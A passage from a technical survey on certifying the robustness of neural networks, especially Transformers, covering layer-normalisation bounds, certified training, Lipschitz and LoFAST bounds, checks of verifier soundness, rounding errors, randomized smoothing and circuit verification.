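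ViT is the more informative test. Only three of the seven tools have results on it. One of its two networks has two layers and cuts each image into 4 patches, and the other has three layers and cuts each image into 16. Both use batch normalisation instead of layer normalisation. α,β-CROWN, which includes GenBaB and won the 2025 competition overall, proved 62.5% of the instances, and no tool found a violation. The other 75 remain open for α,β-CROWN, since the designers had removed nearly all the images that an attack could break.

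Neither the ViT networks nor those in the other two benchmarks process text. The one language benchmark in 2025, safeNLP, uses a Transformer to turn sentences into vectors, but the verifiers check only the small feedforward classifier after it.

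## Changing the network or its training so that it can be certified

The networks in the ViT benchmark use batch normalisation, which is easier to verify than the layer normalisation in standard Transformers. After training, batch normalisation multiplies each coordinate by one constant and adds another, so affine bounds pass through it without loss, whereas layer normalisation divides by a quantity that varies with the input. Such design choices can affect a certificate more than the choice of verifier does.

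### Dividing by a standard deviation

Layer normalisation turns a vector x of d coordinates into w·(x − μ)/σ + b, where w and b are trained constants, μ is the mean of the coordinates, and

σ = √((1/d)·Σ(xᵢ − μ)² + c),

with a small constant c that keeps σ above zero. A verifier has to bound the squares, their average, the square root, the reciprocal and finally a product of two varying quantities.

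The squares cause most of the trouble. The tangent to z² at z = t is 2tz − t², which lies below z² everywhere but can be negative. The square root needs an input that is not negative, so Shi and colleagues use only tangents that stay at or above zero on the whole range [l, u] of z. If that range includes both signs, the only such tangent is the horizontal line at zero. If l is positive, t can be at most 2l, so the right choice is the smaller of 2l and the midpoint. (Their appendix prints "max" here, which would let the line go negative.)

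Suppose an embedding has 256 coordinates, half of them 1 above the mean and half 1 below, so that σ = 1. The perturbation set is an ℓ₂ ball, and c is 10⁻⁵.

| ε | True minimum of σ | Lower bound on σ | Upper bound on 1/σ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.969 | 0.968 | 1.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.944 | 0.585 | 1.71 |
| 0.99 | 0.938 | 0.210 | 4.76 |
| 1.01 | 0.937 | 0.003 | 316 |

At ε = 1.01, any one coordinate can reach the mean, but only by using nearly the whole perturbation. The bound allows all 256 coordinates to reach it simultaneously, so the divisor appears to be almost zero.

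Part of this loss is avoidable, because only the average of the squares enters the square root. The lines that bound the individual squares can therefore go negative as long as their average doesn't. With the tangents at t = 1 and t = −1, the average is at least 1 − ε/8, and the bound on σ at ε = 1.01 rises from 0.003 to 0.935. The improvement is this large because the example bounds the first normalisation, where the perturbation is still a ball. Later normalisations receive bounds that are already loose.

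### What removing the division achieves

Shi and colleagues trained networks with standard layer normalisation, with a version that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation σ, and with none. The distances and radii below are averages for ℓ₂ perturbations of one word.

| Network | Normalisation | Accuracy | Distance to nearest label-changing word | Certified radius |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
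| Yelp, 1 layer | Standard | 91.7% | 15.384 | 0.019 |
| | No division | 91.5% | 1.005 | 0.483 |
| | None | 91.4% | 0.905 | 0.447 |
| Yelp, 2 layers | Standard | 92.0% | 15.507 | 0.002 |
| | No division | 91.5% | 1.103 | 0.149 |
| | None | 91.5% | 1.042 | 0.154 |
| SST, 1 layer | Standard | 83.0% | 15.630 | 0.013 |
| | No division | 83.2% | 0.658 | 0.454 |
| | None | 83.0% | 0.628 | 0.447 |

On the one-layer Yelp network, removing the division makes the certified radius 25 times as large and lowers accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. The two radii can't be compared directly as measures of robustness, because the standard network cancels the overall size of its embeddings, so its embeddings can be much larger. Relative to the distance to the nearest label-changing word, the certified radius grows by a factor of about 390, so the raw radii understate how much the change helps the verifier.

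Neither ratio shows that the network itself became more robust. In the standard network, the distance to that word probably reflects the usual spacing between word vectors more than the network's sensitivity. It averages 15.1 for the most sensitive position in each sentence and 15.4 over all positions, compared with 0.70 and 1.0 without the division.

These networks have at most two layers, and deeper Transformers often need normalisation to train well. Removing the division also requires retraining, and a certificate for the retrained network does not apply to the original. Verifiers for pretrained models therefore still have to handle the division. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, the products of queries and keys are exact for BERT-tiny, which normalises after attention, but need an extra error term for GPT-2, which normalises before it.

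### Turning a bound into a training loss

Another option is to keep the architecture and train the weights so that the bounds are tight. Ordinary training lowers the loss on the original inputs, whereas robust training aims to lower the largest loss in the perturbation set, which is as hard to compute as the minimum margin. Adversarial training uses the worst input an attack can find, so it minimises a lower bound on the largest loss. Certified training minimises an upper bound computed by a verifier.

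With two classes, the usual cross-entropy loss is log(1 + exp(−margin)). It falls as the margin rises, so putting in a lower bound on the margin gives an upper bound on the loss. For the two-neuron network from the first section, at ε = 1:

| Margin used | Value | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the original input | 3 | 0.05 |
| True minimum | 2 | 0.13 |
| Affine lower bound | 1 | 0.31 |
| Interval lower bound | −1 | 1.31 |

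The bounds are formulas in the network's weights, so automatic differentiation can compute how each weight affects the loss, and training proceeds as usual.

The same network shows why intervals work so much better after such training. Near the original input, its margin equals (2x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ + x₂) + 2 = x₁ + 2, which can fall by at most ε. Interval propagation adds up the absolute weights along every path, 2 + 1 for x₁ and 1 + 1 for x₂, so its lower bound falls by 5ε. A network that computes ReLU(x₁) + 2 has the same margin wherever both of the original neurons are active, but it has no paths that cancel. Its interval bound at ε = 1 is 2, the true minimum, and its certified loss is 0.13 instead of 1.31. Gradient descent on the interval loss favours weights of this kind. However, this limits how freely the network can use cancellation, which restricts the functions it can learn.

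### Certified training on Transformers

Xu and colleagues trained Transformers on SST-2 to withstand up to six synonym substitutions, with a loss based on interval or IBP+Backward bounds. The figures for certified training are averages over five runs.

| Training | Accuracy on original texts | Certified for six substitutions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal, certified with intervals | 82.0% | 0.6% |
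| Normal, certified with Forward+Backward | 82.0% | 38.7% |
| On interval bounds | 78.4% | 76.6% |
| On IBP+Backward bounds | 78.5% | 77.4% |

Training on the bounds lowers accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points and roughly doubles the best certified rate. It also makes the choice of bound much less important. On the normally trained network, the certified rate is 38 points higher with affine bounds than with intervals, but after training on the bounds the difference is less than one point.

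The network trained with IBP+Backward can be certified on 77.4% of reviews, whether one word or six may change. It seems to have learned to respond very little when a word is swapped for a listed synonym. It still responds to other differences between reviews, because a constant prediction would be right on only about half of them. The synonym list matters even more here than for an ordinary certificate, because if it pairs two words that should lead to different labels, training teaches the network to ignore the difference.

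Xu and colleagues also trained a network for a single substitution, using a schedule designed for small numbers of substitutions. Its accuracy was slightly better, at 79.2%, but they could certify only 73.9% of reviews against six substitutions. ARC-Tran, the method for programmable text edits, lost even less accuracy with certified training, but its edits were also limited to a few words.

Accuracy can fall much more on tasks that are harder than sentiment classification with a short list of synonyms. On CIFAR-10, the best convolutional network of Xu and colleagues classifies 46% of images correctly and is certified as robust on 33% when each pixel value can change by up to 8/255. Ordinary networks classify well over 90% correctly.

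Computing time is manageable. With K classes, a backward pass has to bound one margin for each rival class, which takes time proportional to K. Xu and colleagues avoid this with loss fusion, which treats the loss as the network's last neuron so that there is only one number to bound. On image networks, loss fusion reduced the time per epoch to between 2.8 and 4.8 times that of ordinary training, and it made training possible with 200 classes, where the earlier approach ran out of memory. Two-class sentiment models gain little from it because they have only one rival class.

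In 2026, Xie and Alanwar showed that when recurrent sequence models are trained with a robust loss on short inputs, the loss can miss the parts of the state that lose information slowly, so the certificates may fail on longer contexts. When they added their bound for repeated contexts to the training loss, small minGRU models (a type of recurrent network) kept most of their certificates and stayed above 80% accuracy in every run, but Mamba fell below 78% in two of three. Transformers have no recurrent state, but their interval bounds also loosen with length, so a certified rate on short reviews need not hold for long documents.

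### Radii from a Lipschitz constant

Certified training still needs a verifier for every new input. A network with a known Lipschitz constant doesn't. This constant, L, limits how far the scores F can move:

‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ ≤ L·‖x′ − x‖ for all x and x′.

If the scores move by an ℓ₂ distance s, the difference between two of them can fall by at most √2·s. The prediction therefore holds within an ℓ₂ radius of

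margin/(√2·L),

where the margin is the one over the closest rival. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on such networks, stress that this takes a single forward pass.

Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives an upper bound on L. A linear layer's constant is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector, and a ReLU's is 1. In the two-neuron network, the weight matrix has spectral norm 2.62 and the margin is 3, so the certified radius is 3/(√2 × 2.62) = 0.81. Affine bounds certify a larger radius, since they still guarantee a margin of 1.23 at radius 1.

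In an ordinary network, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is usually far too large to be useful, so designers hold each layer's constant at 1 or below. They must also train for large margins, for example with the loss max(0, √2·L·ε − margin), which is zero only when the margin is large enough to certify radius ε. Scaling up all the scores doesn't help, since L grows by the same factor as the margin.

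### Why attention has no global constant

This recipe fails for standard attention, as Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in 2021. Three tokens are enough to see why. Let their one-dimensional embeddings be x, a and −a, with all projections equal to 1. At x = 0 the first token's scores are all zero, and it gives each token a weight of ⅓. The derivative of its output with respect to x is then

(1 + 2a²)/3.

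This is 1 for a = 1, 67 for a = 10 and 6,667 for a = 100, so no single L works for all inputs. The ⅓ is the direct effect of x as a value. The rest comes from the query, because a small increase in x shifts weight from −a to a, which changes the output more when the two are further apart.

In this example, the constant has no limit even though the sequence length is fixed at three, because the inputs can be arbitrarily large. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, instead attributes the failure to the unbounded length of the sequence. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that a model with a finite vocabulary only receives inputs from a bounded set, where a finite constant exists. That constant may still be too large to certify anything. According to *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026), the known bounds grow with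 both the length of the sequence and the norm of the inputs.

Layer normalisation has a similar problem. Brau and colleagues note that it can enlarge a change by a factor that grows without limit as the variance of a token's coordinates approaches zero. The same small divisor loosens affine bounds, but here it can actually occur.

Several designs replace the dot product. L2 attention scores two positions by the negative squared distance between query and key. Its Lipschitz constant doesn't depend on the size of the inputs, but it still grows with the sequence length. LipsFormer, designed mainly for stable training, uses scaled cosine similarity, normalisation without the division, and residual connections with small weights. The architecture in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) has a constant of 1 with respect to the query when the context is fixed, and a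 finite constant with respect to the context. In self-attention, a perturbed word is part of both the query and the context, so a certificate would need to combine the two constants.

Residual connections increase the Lipschitz bound further. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) uses the standard rules that Lipschitz constants add when functions are added and multiply when functions are composed. Adding a plain residual connection to a block with constant 1 therefore raises the bound to 2. A six-layer encoder has 12 such blocks, so their combined bound is 2¹² = 4,096.

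### Local sensitivity: LoFAST

A certificate for one input needs only a limit on how far the scores can move from their values at that input, not a constant that holds everywhere. Havens, Araujo and colleagues (2024) derive such a limit, called LoFAST, in *Fine-grained Local Sensitivity Analysis of Standard Dot-Product Self-Attention*. For an input X and an ℓ₂ radius ε, it gives a bound δ on how far the output of attention can move. If δ is computed for the whole network, the prediction is certified when the margin exceeds √2·δ.

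The derivation splits the change in the output into two parts:

1. Keep the attention weights at their original values and let only the values change. The output is then a linear function of the perturbation, so the largest possible change is exactly ζ·ε, where ζ is the largest singular value of a known matrix.
2. Let the attention weights change too. Softmax has Lipschitz constant 1, so the weights move no further than the scores do. Multiplying a bound on this movement by a bound on the size of the projected values limits the second part.

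In the three-token example, the first part contributes ⅓ to the derivative and the second 2a²/3. The second part of LoFAST also grows roughly with the square of the input's size, so the method works only if the inputs to attention stay small.

Havens and colleagues therefore keep the dot product and change most of what surrounds it. They replace layer normalisation with an operation that shortens any vector longer than a set limit and leaves the others unchanged, which has Lipschitz constant 1. They also limit the inputs to each attention head to length 1, give every feedforward block a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and limit the spectral norms of the value and output matrices to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. Too strict a limit lowers accuracy and shrinks the margins that certification depends on.

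For a single attention layer with a residual connection, LoFAST's bound is nearly tight. At ε = 0.1, a gradient attack moves the output by 0.286, and LoFAST gives an upper bound of 0.294. An earlier method, SpecFormer, gives a bound of 197. SpecFormer bounds the Lipschitz constant within the ball of radius ε around the input, which has to hold between any two points in the ball, while LoFAST's bound only has to hold between each point and the centre.

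In a deeper network, each layer's δ becomes the next layer's ε. The layer in this test nearly triples the radius, so three such layers in a row would multiply it by about 25. The true change is likely to be much smaller, because the direction that grows most in one layer is rarely the one that grows most in the next. Unlike affine bounds, LoFAST can't take directions into account, because it passes only a length from one layer to the next.

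### How LoFAST compares with bound propagation

Havens and colleagues compared LoFAST with α,β-CROWN on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using small vision Transformers with the constraints described above. Each entry gives the percentage of images certified for an ℓ₂ ball, and a dash marks a failure caused by numerical overflow.

| Layers | Method | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | Seconds per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
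| 3 | α,β-CROWN | 41.2 | 14.1 | – | 6.7 |
| | LoFAST | 29.1 | 16.0 | 3.0 | 0.055 |
| 4 | α,β-CROWN | 42.9 | – | – | 13.3 |
| | LoFAST | 28.9 | 11.9 | 0.8 | 0.077 |
| 5 | α,β-CROWN | 44.7 | – | – | 20.4 |
| | LoFAST | 27.6 | 8.3 | 0.0 | 0.094 |

LoFAST is 120 to 220 times as fast as α,β-CROWN. At the smallest radius it certifies far fewer images, and its count falls with each added layer while α,β-CROWN's rises. At ε = 0.05 on three layers, LoFAST certifies slightly more. As in earlier comparisons, affine bounds loosen most on wide ranges, and here they eventually overflow.

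LoFAST can be run first, with α,β-CROWN run only on the remaining images. In a separate run on a three-layer network at ε = 0.05, this combination certified 20.0% of images, compared with 14.4% for α,β-CROWN alone, and cut the average time from 6.1 to 4.2 seconds. At ε = 0.02, it certified the same percentage as α,β-CROWN alone in less than half the time.

The comparison favours LoFAST because the networks satisfy the constraints it needs. LoFAST would probably give no useful certificate for an ordinary vision Transformer with long input vectors and unconstrained weights. Havens and colleagues also trained small text classifiers with three and six layers on SST and obtained useful certificates for ℓ₂ perturbations of the embeddings. In those tests, ε limits the total change over all 32 tokens, so each certificate also covers a change of size ε to any single word.

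Havens and colleagues compute the singular values by power iteration, which approaches the true value from below. Brau and colleagues warn that stopping the iteration early underestimates the Lipschitz constant and so overstates the certified radius. A method that approaches the value from above, such as Gram iteration, avoids this problem.

Brau and colleagues know of no Transformer that has been certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Size alone doesn't seem to be the obstacle. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scales a network with Lipschitz constant 1 to between one and two billion parameters and improves certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% at an ℓ₂ radius of 1. The network uses no attention. It moves information between image positions by shifting it, which only rearranges coordinates and so can't enlarge a perturbation.

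## Checking a certificate and stating what it covers

A power iteration that stops too early overstates the certified radius, and nothing in the program's output reveals it. Many other verifier errors are just as hard to notice. A mistake that loosens the bounds reduces the number of certificates, but one that makes them too tight produces more certificates and larger radii, which looks like progress. Anyone evaluating a claim of certified robustness should therefore test the program as well as read the proof.

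### Four tests of the program

The first check uses a radius of zero. The perturbation set then contains only the original input, so every range should shrink to a single number, and the bound on the margin should equal the network's actual margin, up to rounding. In the two-token example with x fixed at 0, both ends of the output range should be 0.5.

If the lower and upper bounds agree with each other but not with the network, the verifier is analysing a different network, perhaps one missing a bias, the position vectors or the division by √d. If the bounds differ or the program crashes, the likely cause is a formula that divides by the width of a range. For example, the slope of the exponential's chord becomes 0/0 when the range has zero width. The quadratic bound of Huang and colleagues has the same problem whenever one factor of a product is fixed, as in nearly every first-layer score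 when one word changes.

This test doesn't check the relaxations, because they should all be exact at radius zero. One can check them by drawing inputs from the perturbation set, running the network on each, and comparing every intermediate value with its bounds. If a value falls outside, the search for the error should start at the earliest step where this happens, since later bounds depend on that step. The inputs should include corners of the set and inputs found by an attack, because random points in high dimensions rarely come close to the worst case.

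The comparison should check the affine bounds at each sampled input as well as the final ranges. GaLileo's published softmax planes contain an error that checking the ranges alone would miss. For 30 scores in [−0.1, 0.1], the upper plane starts at the highest possible attention weight, 0.0404, so the range it gives is correct. But when all scores are zero, the true weight is 1/30 = 0.0333 and the upper plane gives only 0.0330. Checking random points in the box would catch this almost immediately, because the weight exceeds the plane at nearly all of them.

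The next step is to run an adversarial attack on the certified set. A single success refutes the certificate. It means that either a bound is unsound or the attack and the verifier use different sets, for instance because one measures ε in raw pixel values and the other in rescaled ones.

A failed attack is weak evidence, especially if an earlier attack has already filtered the cases. For this reason, Kaulen and colleagues include a warning that the ViT benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. Three other benchmarks in the 2025 competition are better for this purpose:

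- The CIFAR-100 benchmark keeps some instances with known adversarial examples, about 18% of the total.
- Every instance in SoundnessBench has a counterexample, and some are deliberately hard for gradient attacks to find. A "proof" on any of them probably indicates a bug.
- SAT ReLU turns 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable 3-SAT formulas into small networks, so the right answer is known in every case.

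None of these networks contains attention, so a Transformer verifier also needs test cases of its own.

The final check is whether the bounds widen as the radius increases. With interval propagation in exact arithmetic they can never get tighter, so any tightening larger than rounding error is a bug. Affine bounds can get tighter without being wrong. For example, exp(s) − e·s has a true minimum of 0 at s = 1, and the tangent rule of Shi and colleagues can be used to bound the exponential from below. On [0, 1] the rule places the tangent at 0.5 and gives a lower bound of −0.245. On [0, 2] it places the tangent at 0.99 and gives −0.027. Both bounds are sound, and the second also holds on the smaller range. Affine bounds that tighten should therefore be investigated, but the tightening doesn't by itself show an error.

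### Rounding errors

Soundness theorems assume real arithmetic, but computers round their results. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, and 1 if the two large numbers cancel first. The network in exact arithmetic, the verifier's calculation and the deployed network can therefore all give different results.

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) warned that floating-point errors can invalidate a verifier's guarantees. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish between bounding a network's output in exact arithmetic and bounding what the deployed network computes. They built image classifiers whose behaviour depends on numerical precision or on the order of additions. On the same GPU, one was 0.11% accurate when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% accurate when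 it processed ten at a time. Every verifier they tested missed at least some of these behaviours.

These networks were sabotaged, whereas in an ordinary network rounding usually matters only when the margin is very close to zero. The result is more worrying for anyone certifying a network from an untrusted supplier. According to Szász and colleagues, interval arithmetic covers the deployed output if it uses the same precision, rounding and order of operations as the deployed network, but that order can vary from run to run.

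The usual protection against rounding error is outward rounding, which rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. In the three-position softmax example, the exact minimum was 8/7 (1.142857…). Rounding to the nearest thousandth gives 1.143, which is not a valid lower bound because it is greater than the minimum. Outward rounding gives 1.142, which is valid.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi describe how to do this for Vertex-Softmax. The program encloses each exponential in a small interval, carries the intervals through the sums and the division for all K + 1 candidates, and returns the smallest lower endpoint. They checked the method in high-precision decimal arithmetic on 360 random score boxes with up to eight positions, plus one box with an extreme range of scores, and found no violations.

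Their main tables, however, use ordinary floating point. To see whether rounding could have affected the results, they looked for certified margins close to zero. On Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.02, CROWN certified 28 of 500 images and the hybrid verifier certified 70, and no certified margin was below 10⁻⁴. Rounding is therefore unlikely to have created any of these certificates, though this isn't a proof, because the score ranges that enter the softmax step also come from ordinary floating point. Counting margins near zero takes almost no effort, and any paper could include the result.

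The 2025 competition also had rounding and reporting differences. Some tools reported outputs for their counterexamples that didn't match the organisers' own run of the network, so the organisers used only the inputs. The penalty for wrong answers was the same as in 2026, so guessing raised a tool's expected score only if it was right more than 15 times out of 16. Even so, a false proof can go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. The developer of SobolBox describes its "holds" answers as "high-confidence but unsound", and NNV has an option with only probabilistic guarantees. Such answers can earn as many points as a proof unless another tool refutes them.

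### How correct figures can mislead

A certified rate depends heavily on which cases are in the denominator. The table shows three results from the Vertex-Softmax experiments, each calculated in two ways.

| Result | Share of all cases | Share of a favourable subset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vertex-Softmax, ten digits, ε = 0.02 | About 11.3% | 12.9% of correctly classified images |
| Hybrid, Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.02 | 14.0% | 19.6% of correctly classified images |
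| Branch and bound, 32 coordinates, ε = 0.03 | 29% (7 of 24) | 100% of trials that ended with an answer |

The last row shows the effect of leaving out timeouts. Branch and bound certified seven trials, ran out of time or gave no answer on 15, and stopped with an error on two. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi count these last 17 as uncertified and state their denominators, but the denominator is correctly classified images in one table and all images in another, so the rates in the two tables are not directly comparable.

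A certified radius is hard to interpret without knowing which norm it uses. For example, on the one-layer Yelp network of Huang and colleagues, the interpolated planes certify an average radius of 1.28 for ℓ₁, 0.32 for ℓ₂ and 0.0275 for ℓ∞.

The number of perturbed positions matters just as much. Huang and colleagues argue that their method can handle changes at every position, because a change to one word affects all positions from the second layer onwards. This shows that the program can run when every word can change, but the certified radius may not be useful in that case.

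Averages can also be based on very little data. The 60 Yelp cases of Huang and colleagues come from only 20 sentences. On MNIST with 49 tokens and ε = 0.03, Vertex-Softmax raised the certified rate by an average of 46 percentage points over just two training runs, with gains of 33 and 59 points.

### What a report should include

| Item | Details |
| --- | --- |
| Network | Exact weights, accuracy, and every change to normalisation, activation or attention |
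| Perturbation set | Norm, radius and units, or the full list of substitutions; which positions can change, and whether they can change together |
| Property | Which output has to stay the same, and against which alternatives |
| Test cases | Their number, how the researchers chose them, and what they filtered out |
| Outcomes | Separate counts for proofs, counterexamples, timeouts, unknown results and errors, with misclassified inputs in the total |
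| Attack | The strongest attack on the same cases, as an upper limit on what any method could certify |
| Type of guarantee | Deterministic or statistical, with the confidence level if statistical |
| Arithmetic | Precision, rounding and the smallest certified margin |
| Computation | Hardware, time limit and time per case |
| Variation | Medians and ranges alongside the largest gain, and the number of training runs |

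A report has to state whether layer normalisation divides by the standard deviation, because the division strongly affects certified radii. Calling the layer "modified" is too vague. The standard models of Liu and colleagues omit the division.

### How large the certified networks are

Liu and colleagues ran some of the largest recent experiments on robustness to word changes. Their deepest network has six layers, a hidden size of 512, and about 9.4 million weights, excluding embeddings and biases. Their TinyBERT has four layers, 12 heads, hidden sizes of 312 for attention and 1,200 for the feedforward part, and about 4.6 million weights by the same count. The vision Transformers in the 2025 competition's ViT benchmark are far smaller, with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters.

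Certification has gone further in depth alone. The GaLileo experiments of 2024 included 12-layer networks. The baseline bounds of Shi and colleagues also gave radii for these networks, so certification at this depth doesn't depend on GaLileo's own planes, which are in doubt.

GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers and 175 billion parameters, more than 18,000 times as many as the six-layer network. Liu and colleagues expect their optimised method to scale because it takes a fairly constant multiple of the time fixed planes take. But the time for fixed planes grew about nine- to elevenfold when the network went from three layers to six. Certified radii also tend to shrink with depth, so faster hardware alone wouldn't close the gap.

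Generating text also requires bounding many more margins than classifying it. A two-class sentiment classifier has one margin to bound, but a language model chooses each token from tens of thousands and then feeds its choice back in as input. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a verifier would have to bound about ten million margins to prove that a 200-token answer stays the same. Even then, the proof would show only that the wording doesn't change, not that the answer is correct or harmless.

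### Statistical guarantees

Randomized smoothing avoids bounding the network's internal steps. It replaces a classifier f with a smoothed classifier g, which returns the class that f predicts most often when random Gaussian noise is added to the input. If f predicts that class with probability at least p > ½, then g's prediction can't change within an ℓ₂ radius of

σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

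Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it from samples. If f gives the same class for all n noisy copies, p is at least α^(1/n) with confidence 1 − α. With σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, 1,000 copies that all get the same class give a certified radius of 0.62, and 100,000 give 0.95.

The method needs only ordinary runs of the network, so attention requires no special treatment. But the certificate is for g, not f, and it can be wrong with probability up to α. Among 1,000 inputs tested at α = 0.001, we expect at most one false certificate. Having the guarantee in use also requires deploying g, which takes many runs per prediction, and f has to stay accurate under noise. *CERT-ED* and *AdaptDel* apply a similar idea to text, using random deletions instead of Gaussian noise.

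For large language models, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi point to other kinds of guarantee, including certified filters around a model, rules enforced while it runs, and statistical guarantees over a distribution of prompts. A statistical guarantee doesn't establish robustness to an attacker, who doesn't draw prompts at random. If 1,000 randomly drawn prompts produce no failure, the failure rate for that distribution is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. But if one prompt in a million causes a failure, this test will miss it 99.9% of the time, while a worst-case certificate covering that prompt would be false.

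### Certificates for circuits

Another way to handle larger models is to verify only a circuit, a small set of components and connections that carries out one task. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) verifies a circuit in a model the size of GPT-2 small, with 144 attention heads. The circuit's task is to choose a single or double closing quotation mark to match the opening one.

Somani first made the model easier to verify. It uses a piecewise-linear activation, and sparsemax instead of softmax. Further training made it possible to remove layer normalisation with little loss in quality. Somani then replaced the query–key calculation in two selected heads with fixed rules based on token identities and positions, and further trained only those heads' value and output matrices. The final circuit keeps one of the two heads and has three connections: from the embedding to the first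 feedforward block, from that block to the head, and from the head to the output scores.

On a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, the verifier proved that:

- the circuit always chooses the correct quotation mark;
- irrelevant changes of content within the list don't affect the choice;
- each connection is needed for at least some prompts;
- the choice survives any change of up to 0.01 in each coordinate of the final internal vector, from which the model computes its output scores.

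The robustness part covers much less than the certificates in earlier sections. The perturbation is applied after all the attention, so only an affine map remains. The exact radius is therefore the margin divided by the ℓ₁ norm of the difference between two weight vectors, and the smallest radius is 0.015. The proof doesn't cover changes to the words or their embeddings. Running the circuit on all 1,280 prompts would be enough to verify the choice of quotation mark itself, as Somani acknowledges.

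The calculation uses exact rational numbers, so rounding can't affect the proof. However, the proof is about an exported copy of the circuit, and on the tested prompts the copy's output scores differ from those of the running program by at most about 10⁻⁸.

The model also has other ways of solving the task, since it still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts with both selected heads switched off. The proof doesn't extend beyond the list, since the solver found a counterexample outside it.

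Somani had earlier searched for exact circuits instead of building them. On a similar task with brackets, one small circuit was right on all the prompts used to select it but on only 247 of 256 new ones. A later version was right on 255 of 256. The only circuit the search found that was right on all 512 prompts in a further test kept all 144 heads. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* seeks a stronger guarantee by using neural network verifiers to check that a circuit agrees with the full model throughout a continuous region of inputs.
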